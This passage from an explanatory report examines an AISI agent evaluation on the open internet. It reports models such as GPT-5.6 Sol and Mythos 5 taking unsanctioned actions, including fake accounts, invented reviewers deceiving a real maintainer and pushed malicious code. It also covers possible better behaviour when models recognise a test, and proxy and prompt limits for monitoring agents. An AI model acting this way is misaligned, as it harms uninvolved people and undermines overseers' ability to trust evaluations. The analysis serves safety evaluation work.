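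If the same reduction applied to AISI's test, the share of runs with unsanctioned actions would fall from 8.2% (10 in 122) to 0.082% (about one in 1,220). That would be a large gain for very little work, but it would also make the remaining problem hard to find. At that rate, a test of 122 runs has about a 90% chance of showing no unsanctioned actions, so AISI could easily have concluded that the models were safe on the open internet.

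In practice, the reduction is likely to be less than a hundredfold. OpenAI says the tendency "can" drop this far, which may describe the best result rather than the average, and the harness may account for part of the drop. The instruction would also have had to remain effective throughout a 34.5-hour sequence, and OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. It trained a later model to remember them better, which made that model behave as instructed for longer.

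Instructions for an agent working on live systems should specify what it may do as well as where it may go. AISI's prompt listed networks, but most of what went wrong happened on public websites that an agent might have a good reason to visit. A better prompt would allow the agent to download tools, forbid it to create accounts, contact people or publish anything, and tell it to report being blocked if it can't finish within those rules. Such a prompt is quick to write and gives the monitor a clear standard. The proxy should enforce the same rules in case the agent ignores them.

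### Realism and tighter limits

AISI had a serious reason for allowing open internet access, because it tests what models could do in the hands of a capable attacker, who would have internet access and no filters. If the test is too restrictive, the model may score lower than it should, and a government or developer may underestimate the danger. AISI also argues that it exists to find this kind of behaviour in tests. Scientific American reports that AISI considered the Mythos 5 sequence its clearest example of a model behaving in a sustained and potentially deceptive way towards a real person without being specifically asked to.

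Willison was most surprised that AISI had used no network sandboxing. With the classifiers off as well, he thought attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising". The maintainer who had to deal with invented reviewers had not consented to take part in a test.

A simulated internet, with its own code host and imaginary maintainers, would protect outsiders, but it might give misleading results because models can sometimes recognise a test and may behave better when they do. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they know they are being evaluated. If models behave better because they know they are being evaluated, good behaviour in a simulation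 is weak evidence of how they will behave on live systems.

The case for realism is much stronger for reading the internet than for writing to it. Human attackers look up documentation and download tools, so an agent that couldn't do so would be at an unfair disadvantage. But according to OpenAI's account of the incident, the task could have been completed without GPT-5.6 Sol's unsanctioned actions. AISI could measure how much write access matters by running the same range with and without it and comparing how many agents retrieve the flag. If the results were the same, write access would have added risk for outsiders without improving the measurement.
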